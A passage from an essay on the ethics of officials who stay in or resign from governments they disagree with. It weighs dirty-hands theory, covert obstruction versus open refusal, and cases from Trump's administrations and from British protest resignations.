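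Jurecic describes a case that supports this complaint. In May 2017 Rod Rosenstein, who had been deputy attorney general for two weeks, wrote a memo criticising the FBI director, James Comey. Rosenstein knew that Trump had already decided to dismiss Comey, and the White House then presented the memo as the reason for the dismissal. Jurecic points out that however bad Rosenstein felt, he could hardly have said so in the memo. Soon afterwards he appointed a special counsel to take over the investigation into Russia, which did a good deal to restore trust. Jurecic doubts that anguish reliably shows people, in the panic of the moment, whether a compromise is merely painful or is corrupting them.

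By 2004 Walzer allowed far fewer cases, saying that leaders may dirty their hands only when the community's continued existence is at stake, a condition he calls supreme emergency. This would exclude his own earlier torture example and most of what moderating insiders do. Lind could reply that a minority may not survive as a community if the state takes its children. But Walzer was thinking of what leaders owe to the political community they govern, and it is unclear whether a minority within it would count.

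### Can a subordinate have dirty hands?

Walzer's politician sought power and makes the decision himself. Walzer says the people in his two main examples have in an important sense chosen their dilemma, and he declines to discuss those who fall into one. He thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things.

However, Walzer also describes a subordinate with dirty hands. Some firing squads include rifles loaded with blanks, and the men don't know who has them. Walzer sees no harm in this when the execution is justified, since it spares innocent men from feeling like killers. He then imagines a man who believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding moral or political reason. If the chance of having a blank comforts this man, he didn't seriously believe the prisoner was innocent. If he did, he knows he is guilty.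 An official who consoles himself that someone else would have written the same clause is rather like a man who hopes his rifle holds a blank.

Lind's justification is still weaker than the politician's. The politician can at least make sure that the police search any building the prisoner names. The minister can put the harsher clauses back into Lind's milder draft, so Lind does wrong for a benefit that someone else can cancel. The politician also has one man tortured to prevent a separate crime, whereas Lind contributes to the same wrong he is trying to reduce.

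Some insiders may not have dirty hands at all. Jennifer Rubenstein has studied aid agencies in refugee camps where armed groups exploit the agencies' food and medicine. She describes the agencies as having "spattered hands" rather than dirty ones, because they don't intend any harm and other people's actions soil them. The term seems to fit Moltke, whose legal advice was meant to protect people. It doesn't fit Lind, because the rule he drafts would itself order the removal of children.

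### Compromises that nobody should make

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit tries to identify which compromises a good end cannot justify. In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. By humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. He thinks one should refuse such agreements whatever the consequences, because they attack the shared humanity on which morality depends. He regards most bad compromises as merely shabby. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk about his later book, Margalit (2009) says that rotten ones are a tiny subset of political compromises.

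Margalit was thinking of agreements between states and political groups, but Luban has also applied the distinction to individual officials. Lind's rule would take children from their families because of the group they belong to, and it has no end date. If Lind helps establish it, even in its milder form, he seems to be making a rotten compromise.

But Margalit concedes in the lectures that "come what may" is an overstatement, and that one should accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Lind's draft would do to 2,000 children what the party's draft would do to 6,000, and Margalit doesn't say whether harming three times as many people in the same way is "much worse". If it is, the prohibition rules out much less, because insiders who stay to moderate nearly always claim that the alternative would hurt more people. If only the kind of treatment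 matters, Lind must refuse, though 4,000 more children may lose their parents as a result and the refusal would be hard to defend to their families.

Margalit also limits how long anyone may put up with such a wrong for the sake of a better future. The American Constitution allowed the import of slaves until 1808, and James Madison defended the twenty-year delay by arguing that the trade could otherwise have continued forever. Margalit thinks twenty years was close to the limit, and that nobody should impose systematic cruelty on a whole generation so that the next one can live better, again unless this is the only way to prevent something much worse. A version of Lind's rule that expired after ten years would pass this test, but a child taken at six would be sixteen by then, so a generation is far too long a limit when the harm is the loss of a childhood.

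Bargains to save people from the Nazis are a difficult case for Margalit. He considers the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, rotten because of who signed it rather than its terms, and that reasoning might seem to make any deal with the Nazis rotten. *Judging Evil in the Trial of Kastner* describes how Rudolf Kastner negotiated with Adolf Eichmann on behalf of Hungary's Jews, seeking to exchange ten thousand trucks for nearly a million lives. The trucks would have helped Germany, which makes it a bad bargain, but the deal was meant to prevent mass murder, as Margalit's exception requires. Kastner was also bargaining under a threat, and Margalit said in 2009 that he judged coerced deals differently and had no recipe for them. His principles could therefore permit a bargain like Kastner's. They offer less support for Lind, who would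 be giving up some of the victims to spare the rest, whereas Kastner was negotiating for the victims and offering trucks.

### Continuing a wrong in order to end it

Coady considers people who inherit a wrong, such as a new leader who takes office in the middle of an unjust war and wants to stop it. Immediate withdrawal might leave innocent people exposed, so Coady thinks the leader may have reason to keep fighting for a time to withdraw more safely. He calls this extrication. It comes with a duty to change the conditions that made the wrong seem necessary, for instance by removing belligerent officials or rethinking alliances. If the leader makes no such effort, Coady says, the appeal to necessity "should ring hollow".

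Coady is more doubtful about people who join a wrong to restrain it. The philosopher Victor Tadros has defended taking part in an unjust war to make sure that one's side fights with more restraint. Coady replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a single volunteer could hardly have enough effect to outweigh the violations he would have to commit or condone, since armies constantly press soldiers to kill. He finds a stronger case for a conscript who limits the harm that he and others do in an unjust war. Moltke was such a conscript, though he had far more influence than an ordinary soldier.

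Cécile Fabre's work on spying suggests how someone can have a duty within a project they should not be part of. A country planning an unjust war has no right to spy in order to win it. But it may have a duty to spy if this would reveal that one of its targets is civilian, so that it can spare the people there. Fabre calls this a second-best justification and thinks a moral taint remains. Likewise, if Lind does draft the rule, he ought to make it as mild as he can, but that duty doesn't show that he may draft it.

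Lind can't appeal to extrication, because the government has not yet taken any children and he would be helping to start the wrong. Suppose instead that the scheme has been running for four years when he arrives, and he has to redraft it. Cutting the number of children taken from 6,000 to 2,000 would not be extrication if the new rule could run indefinitely. He would need to write in some way out, such as a clause ending the scheme after a year unless parliament renews it, or a right for parents to challenge each removal in court. Unlike a leader who can end a war, Lind can only make it easier for others to end the scheme, so he would also need some reason to think that parliament would let it lapse or that the courts would side with the parents.

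## What an official owes an elected government

Suppose the party that wants to take away 6,000 children won an election after promising to do so. If Tomas Lind quietly gets the number down to 2,000, he spares 4,000 children, but he also overrules the people who voted for the scheme, who had a say in choosing the minister but not in choosing him. Weber concluded that officials should object and then obey. Anyone who finds that too strict still has to explain what entitles an unelected official to weaken an elected government's policy, and larger changes need a stronger justification.

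### Serve faithfully or resign

In *The Ethical Landmine of Undermining a President From Within*, the former CIA officer Priess (2018) argues that officials who dislike a lawful policy should carry it out faithfully or leave. If an order is illegal or unethical, they should try to talk the president out of it. If that fails, they should resign and make sure that Congress or the public finds out. Priess thinks it takes "absolute arrogance" for officials to substitute their own judgement for an elected president's. He also asks where resistance from within would stop. If an economic adviser may take a paper off the president's desk, so may a White House intern, and officials don't agree about which policies are intolerable.

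Priess allows one exception, for an order that would certainly and immediately kill innocent people, such as a president's order to launch nuclear weapons for no reason. Even then, he would expect the officer to block the order openly and accept the consequences.

The usual reply is that winning an election doesn't entitle a government to damage the next one. Bauer (2023), in *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding*, points out that officials trained to carry out their superiors' choices neutrally may become accomplices when those superiors are dismantling democracy. Just Security's *In Defense of NYT's Anonymous* argues that officials should not obstruct even drastic policies, because the voters chose them, but may use lawful means to block attacks on the courts, the press or elections. The article concedes that such attacks often look like ordinary policy, as when a government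 that wants to silence reporters announces a campaign against leaks. It also says that most officials see too little of what the government is doing to judge, and that the choice becomes easier if Congress has stopped checking the president.

This distinction seems right, but it doesn't help Lind, whose government is being cruel to a minority while leaving elections and courts intact. He could argue that no majority may take children from their parents because of the group they belong to. That is a good reason to refuse to write the rule, but a weaker one for deciding privately how many children the state should take, particularly if a court could strike down the whole scheme.

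People who welcome officials' resistance to a government they oppose should also consider resistance to a government they support. *Civil Servant Suits* (2014), an article in the Yale Law Journal, discusses ten immigration agents who sued the Obama administration over its decision not to deport certain people brought to the country illegally as children. The agents said the law required them to carry out these deportations. Someone who thinks the agents should have obeyed needs a reason for treating officials who resisted Donald Trump differently. Believing that Trump was wrong is not enough, because the agents believed the same of Obama.

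### Advising, delaying, withholding and disobeying

Much depends on what the official actually does. Say the minister wants Lind's finished rule by 1 June.

Lind can advise against the policy. This takes no power from the voters, since the minister still decides. A professional who kept quiet would be failing at the job. The objection applies only if he slants the advice, for instance by exaggerating the legal risk because he hates the policy. Lewis Strauss suspected Oppenheimer's committee of something similar when its members gave technical reasons against a bomb they had opposed on moral grounds.

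He can delay the rule until December. Clark reports that after the 2016 election some commentators recommended this tactic to federal employees and called it slow-rolling. If an office holds up each policy it dislikes for a year, a government with a four-year term loses a quarter of its time to carry out those promises, and voters cannot remove the office. In the lecture quoted in *No! Minister*, Douglas Wass said that an official's duty to pursue ministers' objectives energetically far outweighs any qualms about them.

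But legislatures often require delay by making governments consult the public, gather evidence and wait for legal advice. An official who insists on these steps is obeying elected people too. Yet an official who opposes the policy can insist on the same steps to obstruct it. *Uncivil Obedience* describes people who disrupt a system by following its rules to the letter. Shinar, in *Dissenting from Within*, finds that officials' resistance is pervasive and often takes the form of ordinary interpretation and priority-setting, so no rule could eliminate it. Lind can at least ask himself whether he would demand the same consultation for a policy he liked.

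The official can secretly obstruct the minister by hiding the draft or failing to mention that it needs a signature. The democratic objection is most serious here, because a minister who doesn't know about the obstruction can't overrule it, and voters will credit or blame the minister for a decision somebody else made. The official's oath and professional duty do little to answer this objection, since they give him reasons to refuse but no general licence to deceive.

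Finally, Lind can disobey by telling the minister that he won't write the rule. This leaves the elected government in control, even though it looks like the most defiant course, because the minister can dismiss him and find another lawyer. In January 2017 Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, told the Justice Department not to defend Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Trump dismissed her the same day, so voters lost very little control over the government.

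*Civil Servant Suits* finds that American federal employees have a right, under statutes and the common law, to resist unlawful orders, though they rarely use it. They also swear to support and defend the Constitution, not the president. But the same oath commits them to discharge their duties "well and faithfully", so both supporters and opponents of refusal can appeal to it.

Refusing a lawful order is harder to justify. The legal scholar Jennifer Nou, whose argument Jotwell summarises, thinks that career officials may do so openly under strict conditions. Their superiors must have stopped listening to expert advice, and the officials must have tried every internal remedy that isn't futile. The order must clearly violate a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality. Officials should also keep to matters within their expertise, respect the norms of their profession and accept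 the legal consequences. Nou answers the objection that they could simply quit by arguing that quitting also harms them and the government. The Jotwell reviewer adds that the disobedience should be proportionate, since a clear violation can still be trivial.

British officials have less to appeal to when they oppose a government. Yong argues in *Bureaucracy and Distrust* (2025) that a civil servant's primary duty is to support the government of the day, because ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. He thinks this leaves the civil service vulnerable if a government sets out to weaken democracy.

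Officials who stay to moderate a government have influence because they can go on delaying and withholding for years, but these are the acts that wrong the voters most. They often lose their posts for the acts that wrong voters least.

### The "adults in the room"

In September 2018 the New York Times published an anonymous article by a senior official in the Trump administration, which The Irish Times also ran as *I am part of the resistance inside the Trump administration*. The official wrote that many of Trump's own appointees were working to frustrate his "misguided impulses", and assured readers that there were "adults in the room". The official called the result a "two-track presidency", in which Trump praised autocrats while his staff punished Russia for poisoning a former spy in Britain. In 2020 Miles Taylor, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, said he had written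 the article.

Taylor's complaints mixed Trump's hostility to the press with his hostility to free trade. Under Just Security's distinction, officials could resist attacks on a free press, but trade is an ordinary policy question and Trump had campaigned on it. Taylor also wrote that cabinet members had whispered about the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unfit, but that nobody wanted a constitutional crisis. The officials therefore passed over a procedure that would have required them to act openly and let Congress decide, and instead worked against the president without answering to anyone.

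Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, went furthest in withholding. According to Bob Woodward's book *Fear*, he took a letter from Trump's desk in 2017 that would have withdrawn the United States from its trade agreement with South Korea, and told an associate he did it to protect the country. Cohn said the book did not accurately portray his experience, but Priess reports that H. R. McMaster, the former national security adviser, called Cohn's action "wholly appropriate". Fleishman (2018) notes Woodward's claim that staff also removed other papers, and that Trump never asked about them.

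Cohn's defenders can point out that Congress had approved the agreement, and that Trump signed a revised version in 2018 instead of leaving. If Trump forgot about the letter, he may not have strongly wanted to withdraw. But he had attacked the agreement as "job-killing" during the campaign, and he was still the president voters had elected, even if he was forgetful. Cohn could also have made his case to Trump directly. In August 2017 he had publicly criticised Trump's response to a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, saying that he was staying out of duty to the American people. He resigned in March 2018 after arguing openly about tariffs and losing.

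James Mattis, the defence secretary, resigned in December 2018, the day after Trump announced that American troops would leave Syria. In his letter he stressed his belief in alliances and said that the president had a right to a defence secretary who agreed with him. This is very close to Priess's advice. By Woodward's account, Mattis had been less straightforward in 2017. When Trump told him by telephone to have the Syrian president killed, Mattis agreed, hung up and told an aide that they would not do it. But he then brought Trump a choice of air strikes, and Trump picked one, so the president at least made the final decision.

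Mark Esper, who became defense secretary in 2019, stayed partly because he feared what a loyalist would do in his place. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump threatened to send the regular army into American cities. Esper opposed this in private and then at a press conference, and Trump did not send the troops. Esper's defenders credit him with averting a disaster, and since he objected openly, it is hard to see how he wronged any voter.

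Esper's critics object to his walk with Trump across Lafayette Square, near the White House, on 1 June, after police had driven out protesters with tear gas. James Miller, a member of a Pentagon advisory board, resigned the next day. In his letter, which Clark quotes, Miller told Esper that he might not have been able to stop Trump, but "you could have chosen to oppose it". Another Pentagon employee resigned because he had lost faith that Esper and Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would refuse unlawful orders. Neither critic knew how much the two men were resisting in private, and Friedrich Reck misjudged Moltke for the same reason.

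Trump dismissed Esper in November 2020, just after losing the election, so we can partly check Esper's prediction. The acting secretary who replaced him, Christopher Miller, did not use the army to keep Trump in office. But Milley was still there, and Miller had only ten weeks, so a loyalist with more time might have behaved as Esper feared. In January 2021 Esper joined Mattis and the eight other living former defence secretaries in a public letter saying that the military had no role in settling election disputes, which he could not easily have signed in office.

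Milley had also walked across the square. He apologised publicly and drafted a letter of resignation, but decided not to send it. According to the journalists Susan Glasser and Peter Baker, he told his staff that he would fight from the inside, above all to prevent an unnecessary war and to keep troops from being used against Americans. The democratic objection is especially serious for a general, because elected civilians are supposed to control the army. But Milley also used civilian control as an argument against resigning. When senators asked him in 2021 why he had not left when Joe Biden rejected his advice on Afghanistan, he said that for an officer to resign over rejected advice would be an act of political defiance. Priess treats resignation as the respectful course, but a general who leaves in protest also puts pressure on an elected president.

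These men mostly stopped sudden decisions on war and trade. They did not prevent the administration from rescinding more than a hundred environmental rules, and some of them did not want to. Their restraint depended on what they happened to disagree with, and Priess finds this the hardest feature of such resistance to accept.

### Birx and the reports to governors

Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, gave some of her advice openly and concealed some of it from White House staff. She travelled to dozens of states to urge governors to require masks. She writes in her 2022 memoir that when White House staff cut recommendations from her weekly reports to the states, she put them back in less conspicuous places before sending the reports.

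Her superiors did not know about this, so it counts as withholding. But she had a professional defense that Cohn lacked, because he took a decision away from the person entitled to make it. The reports were supposed to give governors medical advice, and she was restoring information to governors who had to make a decision. They were elected too, and they could reject whatever she recommended.

Birx's conduct in public is harder to defend, because her presence made Trump's statements about the virus seem better founded than they were. The Constitutionalist argues that the doctor's rule of doing no harm applies to public officials in general. On this view, officials should mitigate harm while they can, but when that means helping to inflict it, they must consider resigning more seriously, and it is not self-indulgent to do so. The article concludes that Birx lacked prudence, which it regards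 as the chief political virtue. Nobody knows how many lives her visits to the states saved, or how many people believed Trump because she was standing beside him.

### Newland and the executive orders

Erica Newland worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which reviews executive orders before the president issues them. By custom, the president does not issue an order that the office rejects. In *A Practitioner's Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), Newland recalls that when Trump won the 2016 election, she knew she had to stay because she shuddered to think who would replace her.

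Newland did nearly everything that Luban asks of an insider. She sought out troubling assignments because they gave her the best chance to make an order less cruel and more lawful. She argued with her politically appointed bosses, sometimes shouting at them, and regularly asked herself whether it was time to go. Then the department gave her an award for her work on executive orders, which she took as proof that she could have objected much more. She left in late 2018, having used up her influence and begun to feel numb.

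The democratic objection hardly applies to Newland, because her job was to keep orders within the law and she did it openly. But she came to doubt the balance premise. Luban asks how much freedom officials have to act, and Newland also asks whether officials who stay give the regime more freedom to act. She thinks Trump was weak in 2017. Many Republicans distrusted him, a special counsel was investigating his campaign, and judges he had not appointed still controlled the courts. In her view, competent lawyers who corrected his orders made him look stable and respectable when he most needed it.

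The travel ban is Newland's best evidence. Courts blocked the first two versions, and the Supreme Court upheld the third in June 2018. Clark reports that Newland believes the department's lawyers narrowed the later versions, which made them harder for courts to block. Tomas Lind faced the same problem because his milder draft was much more likely to pass.

She also points to the 2020 election, when Trump's campaign had neither skilled government lawyers nor leading private firms and lost repeatedly in court, even before Republican judges. That comparison is weaker because the campaign had no good evidence of fraud, and better lawyers couldn't have supplied any.

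Newland now believes that she and her colleagues should have resigned together early on, though she excludes some of the department, such as prosecutors of ordinary medical fraud. The replacement argument assumes that one person leaves and another takes the job, so it wouldn't apply to a mass resignation. But each lawyer has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and leaving the department can mean giving up a career. Newland therefore wants outsiders to change the incentives. Law schools could help pay people who leave in the first year, and law firms could warn that they will ask applicants about their work for such a government.

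A president has no right to particular people's labour and is free to hire others. This weakens the objection that officials who resign en masse to hinder a new president also defy the voters.

### More than a hundred resignations

Clark's review of principled resignations in Trump's first term covers anyone who indicated that they left because they disagreed with something he had done or said. Fifty-five had full-time jobs and 87 had part-time ones, mostly on advisory boards. Only 21 were career civil servants. Most of those who resigned therefore gave up little and had never had much chance to moderate anything. Clark thinks far more people resigned this way than under earlier presidents, though she knows of no comparable list.

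Some left to avoid a specific task. The senior American diplomat in Beijing would have had to notify China that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and a spokesman for the immigration service refused to defend figures he knew were false. Others concluded they could achieve nothing by staying. The largest group wanted to distance themselves from policies or remarks they had no part in, as dozens did after Charlottesville. Several said their oath required them to leave.

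Clark found that officials had the most power when they threatened to leave together. In January 2021 Trump planned to replace the acting attorney general with someone who would use the Justice Department to overturn the election. The department's political appointees threatened to resign together, and he backed down. The democratic objection does not apply to them, because they told the president openly what they would do and were defending the voters' decision against him.

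### What changed in the second term

Trump's second term began in January 2025 with few senior officials likely to restrain him. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argued in *Foreign Affairs* that February that establishment Republicans and technocrats had largely constrained him in his first term, and that he now meant to govern with loyalists.

Some events fit this view. In 2020 Esper had helped to talk Trump out of using regular troops. In June 2025, with Pete Hegseth as defence secretary, Trump sent the National Guard and several hundred marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, although California's governor objected. In April 2025 Trump had announced tariffs on nearly every country, including South Korea, and no adviser took the papers off his desk. Markets and courts can also restrain a president, though usually after he has acted. Trump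 suspended most of the higher tariff rates within a week, after investors began selling American government bonds, and a federal judge later ruled that the troops in Los Angeles had illegally done police work.

The absence of moderators can't explain the whole difference, because much else had changed. Trump had four years' experience and firm control of his party. In 2024 the Supreme Court had given presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order to make it easier to dismiss many career officials who influence policy. Within a week he had removed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside departments. Resisting him had also become more dangerous. He ordered an investigation of Taylor, and Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail.

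Career staff faced the same choice in worse conditions. *Civil servant exodus* (Kucinskas and Zylan, 2025) describes federal employees struggling to decide whether to stay, speak up or leave. Some left in protest, including prosecutors in 2025 and 2026. Newland thought that staying strengthens a leader most while he is still weak, and that it may be the better choice once he is secure. By that test, officials had more reason to stay in 2025 than in 2017, but only if they still had some room to act.

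The two terms are also not independent. Nou warned in 2019 that disobedience by civil servants would provoke a backlash from presidents. Trump spent years complaining about disloyal officials, and he had learned from Taylor's article and Woodward's book in detail what some of them were doing. If their resistance is partly why he chose loyalists the second time, some of what the moderators prevented in his first term was only postponed, and their successors were less able to prevent it. He might have chosen loyalists anyway, since he had demanded personal loyalty from the beginning.

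## What resigning in protest achieves

According to the alternatives premise, insiders could do nothing more useful outside the government than inside it. To test this, we need to know both what resignations have changed and how much influence each official gave up by leaving, because even a resignation that achieves little may be better than staying in a post where the official can achieve nothing.

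### Office as a promise

J. Patrick Dobel treats taking office as a promise to meet its obligations. That promise depends on officials being able to make and keep promises, do the work competently, and be effective in the post. If any of these conditions fails, he argues, they have a strong moral reason to resign. He thinks most writing on resignation focuses too much on dramatic disagreements over principle, when officials usually resign for more varied and ordinary reasons.

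Alexandra Hall Hall's job at the British embassy in Washington was to explain Brexit to Americans, and she had also promised to be honest. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go* she recalls that by late 2019 she thought her talking points made it impossible to do both. The strain was also damaging her health, which can eventually make anyone less competent. Kurt Volker, Trump's special representative for Ukraine, lost his effectiveness without any quarrel over policy. When the scandal that led to Trump's first impeachment broke in 2019, Volker could no longer travel for the job and thought Russia would not take him seriously.

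Two colleagues resigned over Bosnia in August 1993. Stephen Walker, of the Croatia desk, had no influence left. The diplomat Steve Walker (no relation) writes that superiors suspected Stephen Walker's office of leaking and had shut it out of policymaking. Twelve officers had already dissented formally, without result. But Marshall Harris, of the Bosnia desk, still thought he was useful. In ADST's *Interview with Marshall Freeman Harris* (1998), recorded the month he resigned, he says he could have gone on working from within, and that his policy papers would probably have been weaker if somebody else had drafted them. He left because he refused to help carry out the partition of a member state of the United Nations.

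Stephen Walker's protest needed to do only a little good to be worth more than staying. Harris gave up real influence, so his protest had to achieve more, unless he was right that he could not take part at all. Harris told the interviewer that he would have resigned even if Bosnia had already accepted partition, though more quietly, because speaking out would have had less point.

Dobel accepts that people's obligations change when resigning would endanger them or their dependants. In *Ethics and Resignation*, Ryan (2003) describes asking students to imagine what would make them resign from a government post. Young Canadians readily thought of reasons. Many of his international students were already officials. Some of the international students could not imagine giving up a good job, and one said that no newspaper in the country would ever mention a resigner's name again.

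### Why British ministers protested more often

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior political office-holders who left by choice between 1900 and 1970, excluding those who probably left because of age or ill health. They counted a departure as a protest if the official criticised the government clearly and openly between six months before leaving and two years after. Martin Herz gives their figures in a review for the Foreign Service Journal (1975).

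| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Left by choice | 389 | 78 |
| Left in public protest | 34 (9%) | 42 (54%) |
| Protesters who later regained equal or higher office | 1 of 34 (3%) | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| Quiet leavers who did so | 73 of 355 (21%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |

If Americans who resigned in protest had returned at the same rate as those who left quietly, about seven of the 34 would have come back. The chance of one or none returning would have been about 0.4 percent. In Britain, protesting made almost no difference to whether people returned.

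Like Thomson, Weisband and Franck pointed out that British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament, which leaves them a platform and a political career. British cabinet members also share responsibility, which encourages them to use their own judgement. American cabinet members mostly came from business or law. Weisband and Franck proposed amending the Constitution to require presidents to choose their cabinets from members of Congress, who would keep their seats.

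Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, thought the British and American systems were too different to compare. Officials who left quietly also returned to government twice as often in Britain as in the United States, so protest cannot explain the whole difference between the countries. An American who never returned may have lost interest in government, or the other party may have won the next election. Shapiro added that Congress has its own powers to investigate a president, whereas a British opposition has few and so depends more on ministers who break with the government.

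These figures measure the effect of protest on careers, not on policy. Weisband and Franck thought a protest resignation improved public debate even when the policy stayed the same. Shapiro was less sure, because people who have just resigned want to be proved right and may tell the story selectively.

The figures also leave out career officials, whom Weisband and Franck thought should hardly ever resign publicly. The Institute for Government's *Absent resignations* likewise argues that expecting British civil servants to resign on principle would undermine ministers' mandate. It summarises the advice from an event on great resignations, which was to resign only in your thirties and, unless there is a world war on, to expect to change only your own career prospects. So the British tradition of resigning in protest doesn't help someone like Hall Hall, who had no seat in Parliament to go back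 to.

### Whether anyone can still act on it

A resignation can change a decision only if people with power over that decision hear about the resignation in time. Robin Cook, the leader of the House of Commons and a former foreign secretary, resigned from the British cabinet on 17 March 2003, the day before Parliament voted on the invasion of Iraq. He told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense, and members broke with custom by applauding him. The next day 139 Labour members voted that the case for war was not yet made, compared with about 120 in a similar vote in February. The government still won easily, with the support of most Conservatives, and the invasion began two days later. Cook may have persuaded some of the extra rebels, but the government had also just given up seeking a further United Nations resolution, which could also explain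 the increase.

Clare Short, the international development secretary, had called Tony Blair's policy reckless and threatened to resign if he went to war without that resolution. She stayed, voted for the war, and said Blair had assured her that the United Nations would have a leading role in rebuilding Iraq. She resigned on 12 May, saying he had broken those assurances. Her resignation could have lost Blair votes in March, but by May the invasion was over. Like officials in the effectiveness trap, she stayed to preserve her influence and had less of it by the time she left, though a minister who really could have secured a better reconstruction would have had good reason to wait.

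Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980. He told Carter beforehand that he would resign whether or not it succeeded, but kept this secret until the mission was over, because publicity would have endangered the soldiers. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. Since Vance had already decided to resign, he could not fairly be accused of leaving because the mission failed, but resigning afterwards could not prevent it. His deputy, Warren Christopher, stayed and negotiated the agreement that freed the hostages the following January.

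The American resignation with the clearest effect came during the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding recordings of White House conversations. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Shapiro credits the two men with helping to force Nixon to hand over the recordings, get a new special prosecutor appointed and start the impeachment investigation. The other party controlled Congress, and the courts had already ordered Nixon to produce the recordings, so the resignations alarmed people who could act.

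In February 2025, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams, while keeping the option of bringing them again. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, resigned, as did several other lawyers. She wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration enforcement in return for the dismissal, which they denied. The day after she resigned, another government lawyer signed the request to dismiss the charges. But federal prosecutors need a court's permission to drop an indictment. In April the judge said the arrangement smacked of a bargain and dismissed the charges permanently, so that the government could not control the mayor by threatening to revive them. He might have reached the same decision without the resignations, but Sassoon's letter gave him an account from inside the office.

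The New York prosecutors also had a specific order to refuse. Clark reports that Benjamin Wittes, who writes on national security law, advised officials in 2016 not to resign over abuses they only anticipated, because resigning over an actual abuse would do more to rally public opinion.

US policy on Bosnia took much longer to change. George Kenney, who managed Yugoslav affairs day-to-day at the State Department, resigned in 1992, and newspapers put his resignation letter on their front pages. After leaving, Harris worked for a congressman who was prominent on Bosnia, and he and Stephen Walker helped found an advocacy group. Both men had objected to the arms embargo that kept Bosnia's government short of weapons. In the summer of 1995 Congress voted to lift the embargo, but Bill Clinton vetoed the bill. NATO began its main bombing campaign that August, after Bosnian Serb forces murdered about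 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica. The officials who resigned may have helped build support in Congress, but the massacre and the later shelling of civilians in Sarajevo are much more likely explanations for the change in policy.

The public also learned about the war from officials who stayed. According to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), Jon Western, an intelligence analyst who also later resigned, wrote a secret assessment in January 1993 that Serbian forces were still running 135 prison camps. Somebody else leaked it, and the New York Times reported it the next day. Officials who resign are not always reliable sources. Kenney, an influential voice early in the war, later expressed doubts about the scale of the killing.

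In 2017, the four officials who had resigned over Bosnia didn't regret leaving, but they generally advised dissenters in the Trump administration to stay as long as possible. Kenney thought nobody would listen to a middle-ranking official who resigned. Harris recalled giving long television interviews on his own, and contrasted them with a recent panel where eight guests competed for airtime.

Hall Hall agreed with them about her own departure. She thinks her resignation "alone" had no impact. The formal complaint she had made earlier about her talking points achieved more, because it led the Foreign Office to have a career official, not a political adviser, give them final approval, though ministers went on using the old lines. Her resignation was hardly a full test of protest, however, because she agreed not to publicise it before the general election of December 2019, and refused interviews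 after somebody leaked her letter.

After leaving the Trump administration, Miles Taylor organised former officials to campaign against Trump's re-election in 2020. He says the result came down to about 40,000 votes in six states, and that former officials' testimony won over the disaffected Republicans who decided it. But with a margin that small, almost anything that moved a few votes could have been decisive.

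Some resignations mainly inform later judgements of a policy. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, left in March 2003 because she thought invading Iraq without a further resolution was unlawful. In her resignation letter, which the BBC later obtained, she wrote that her office had consistently given the same advice. Carne Ross, a British diplomat who had worked on Iraq at the United Nations, resigned in 2004 after giving secret evidence to an official review. Its publication added to calls for a full public inquiry, and that inquiry largely supported his account in 2016, years after the war had ended.

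### Do worse people take over?

Marginal Revolution describes principled resignations as adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often the most likely to claim. In a government office, the people readiest to resign over one bad order may be the most likely to resist the next. Suppose four lawyers in an office of ten would refuse an unlawful order. If three of them resign and the minister replaces them with people who would sign anything, only one remains who would refuse. Unlike the replacement argument, which is about one official's successor, this objection is about how the whole institution changes as more people leave.

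Resignations can also deprive an office of people it needs for other work. Federal prosecutors in Minnesota resigned in January 2026 after an immigration agent killed a woman named Renee Good. They objected that the Justice Department was pressing them to investigate her widow instead of the agent, and that it was taking resources away from important fraud cases. Their departure also took experienced lawyers away from those cases.

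The objection assumes that dissenters could have stayed without carrying out the order. In New York, the Justice Department put two of the prosecutors on leave for refusing to cooperate, so that office would probably have lost them even if nobody had resigned. If a minister dismisses everyone who refuses, resigning harms the institution little more than refusing would.

Dissenters who stay may also stop dissenting. Marginal Revolution raised this concern, as Arendt had, but concluded in January 2026 that officials were more useful inside government, where they could demand orders in writing, complain to inspectors general and build alliances. Complaints to inspectors general already offered less protection by then, because Trump had removed many inspectors general a year earlier.

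In some well-known cases the successor was not obviously worse. Carter replaced Vance with Edmund Muskie, a respected senator. Senator Jeff Flake announced in 2017 that he would not seek re-election because of his disagreements with Trump. ASU Now's *Political exits on the rise* (2018) noted that the candidates for his seat included Joe Arpaio, a controversial former sheriff. Arpaio lost the primary, and a Democrat won the seat. But Carter wasn't trying to purge dissenters, and voters chose Flake's successor. The risk of a worse successor is greater when the leader an official is resisting picks the replacement.

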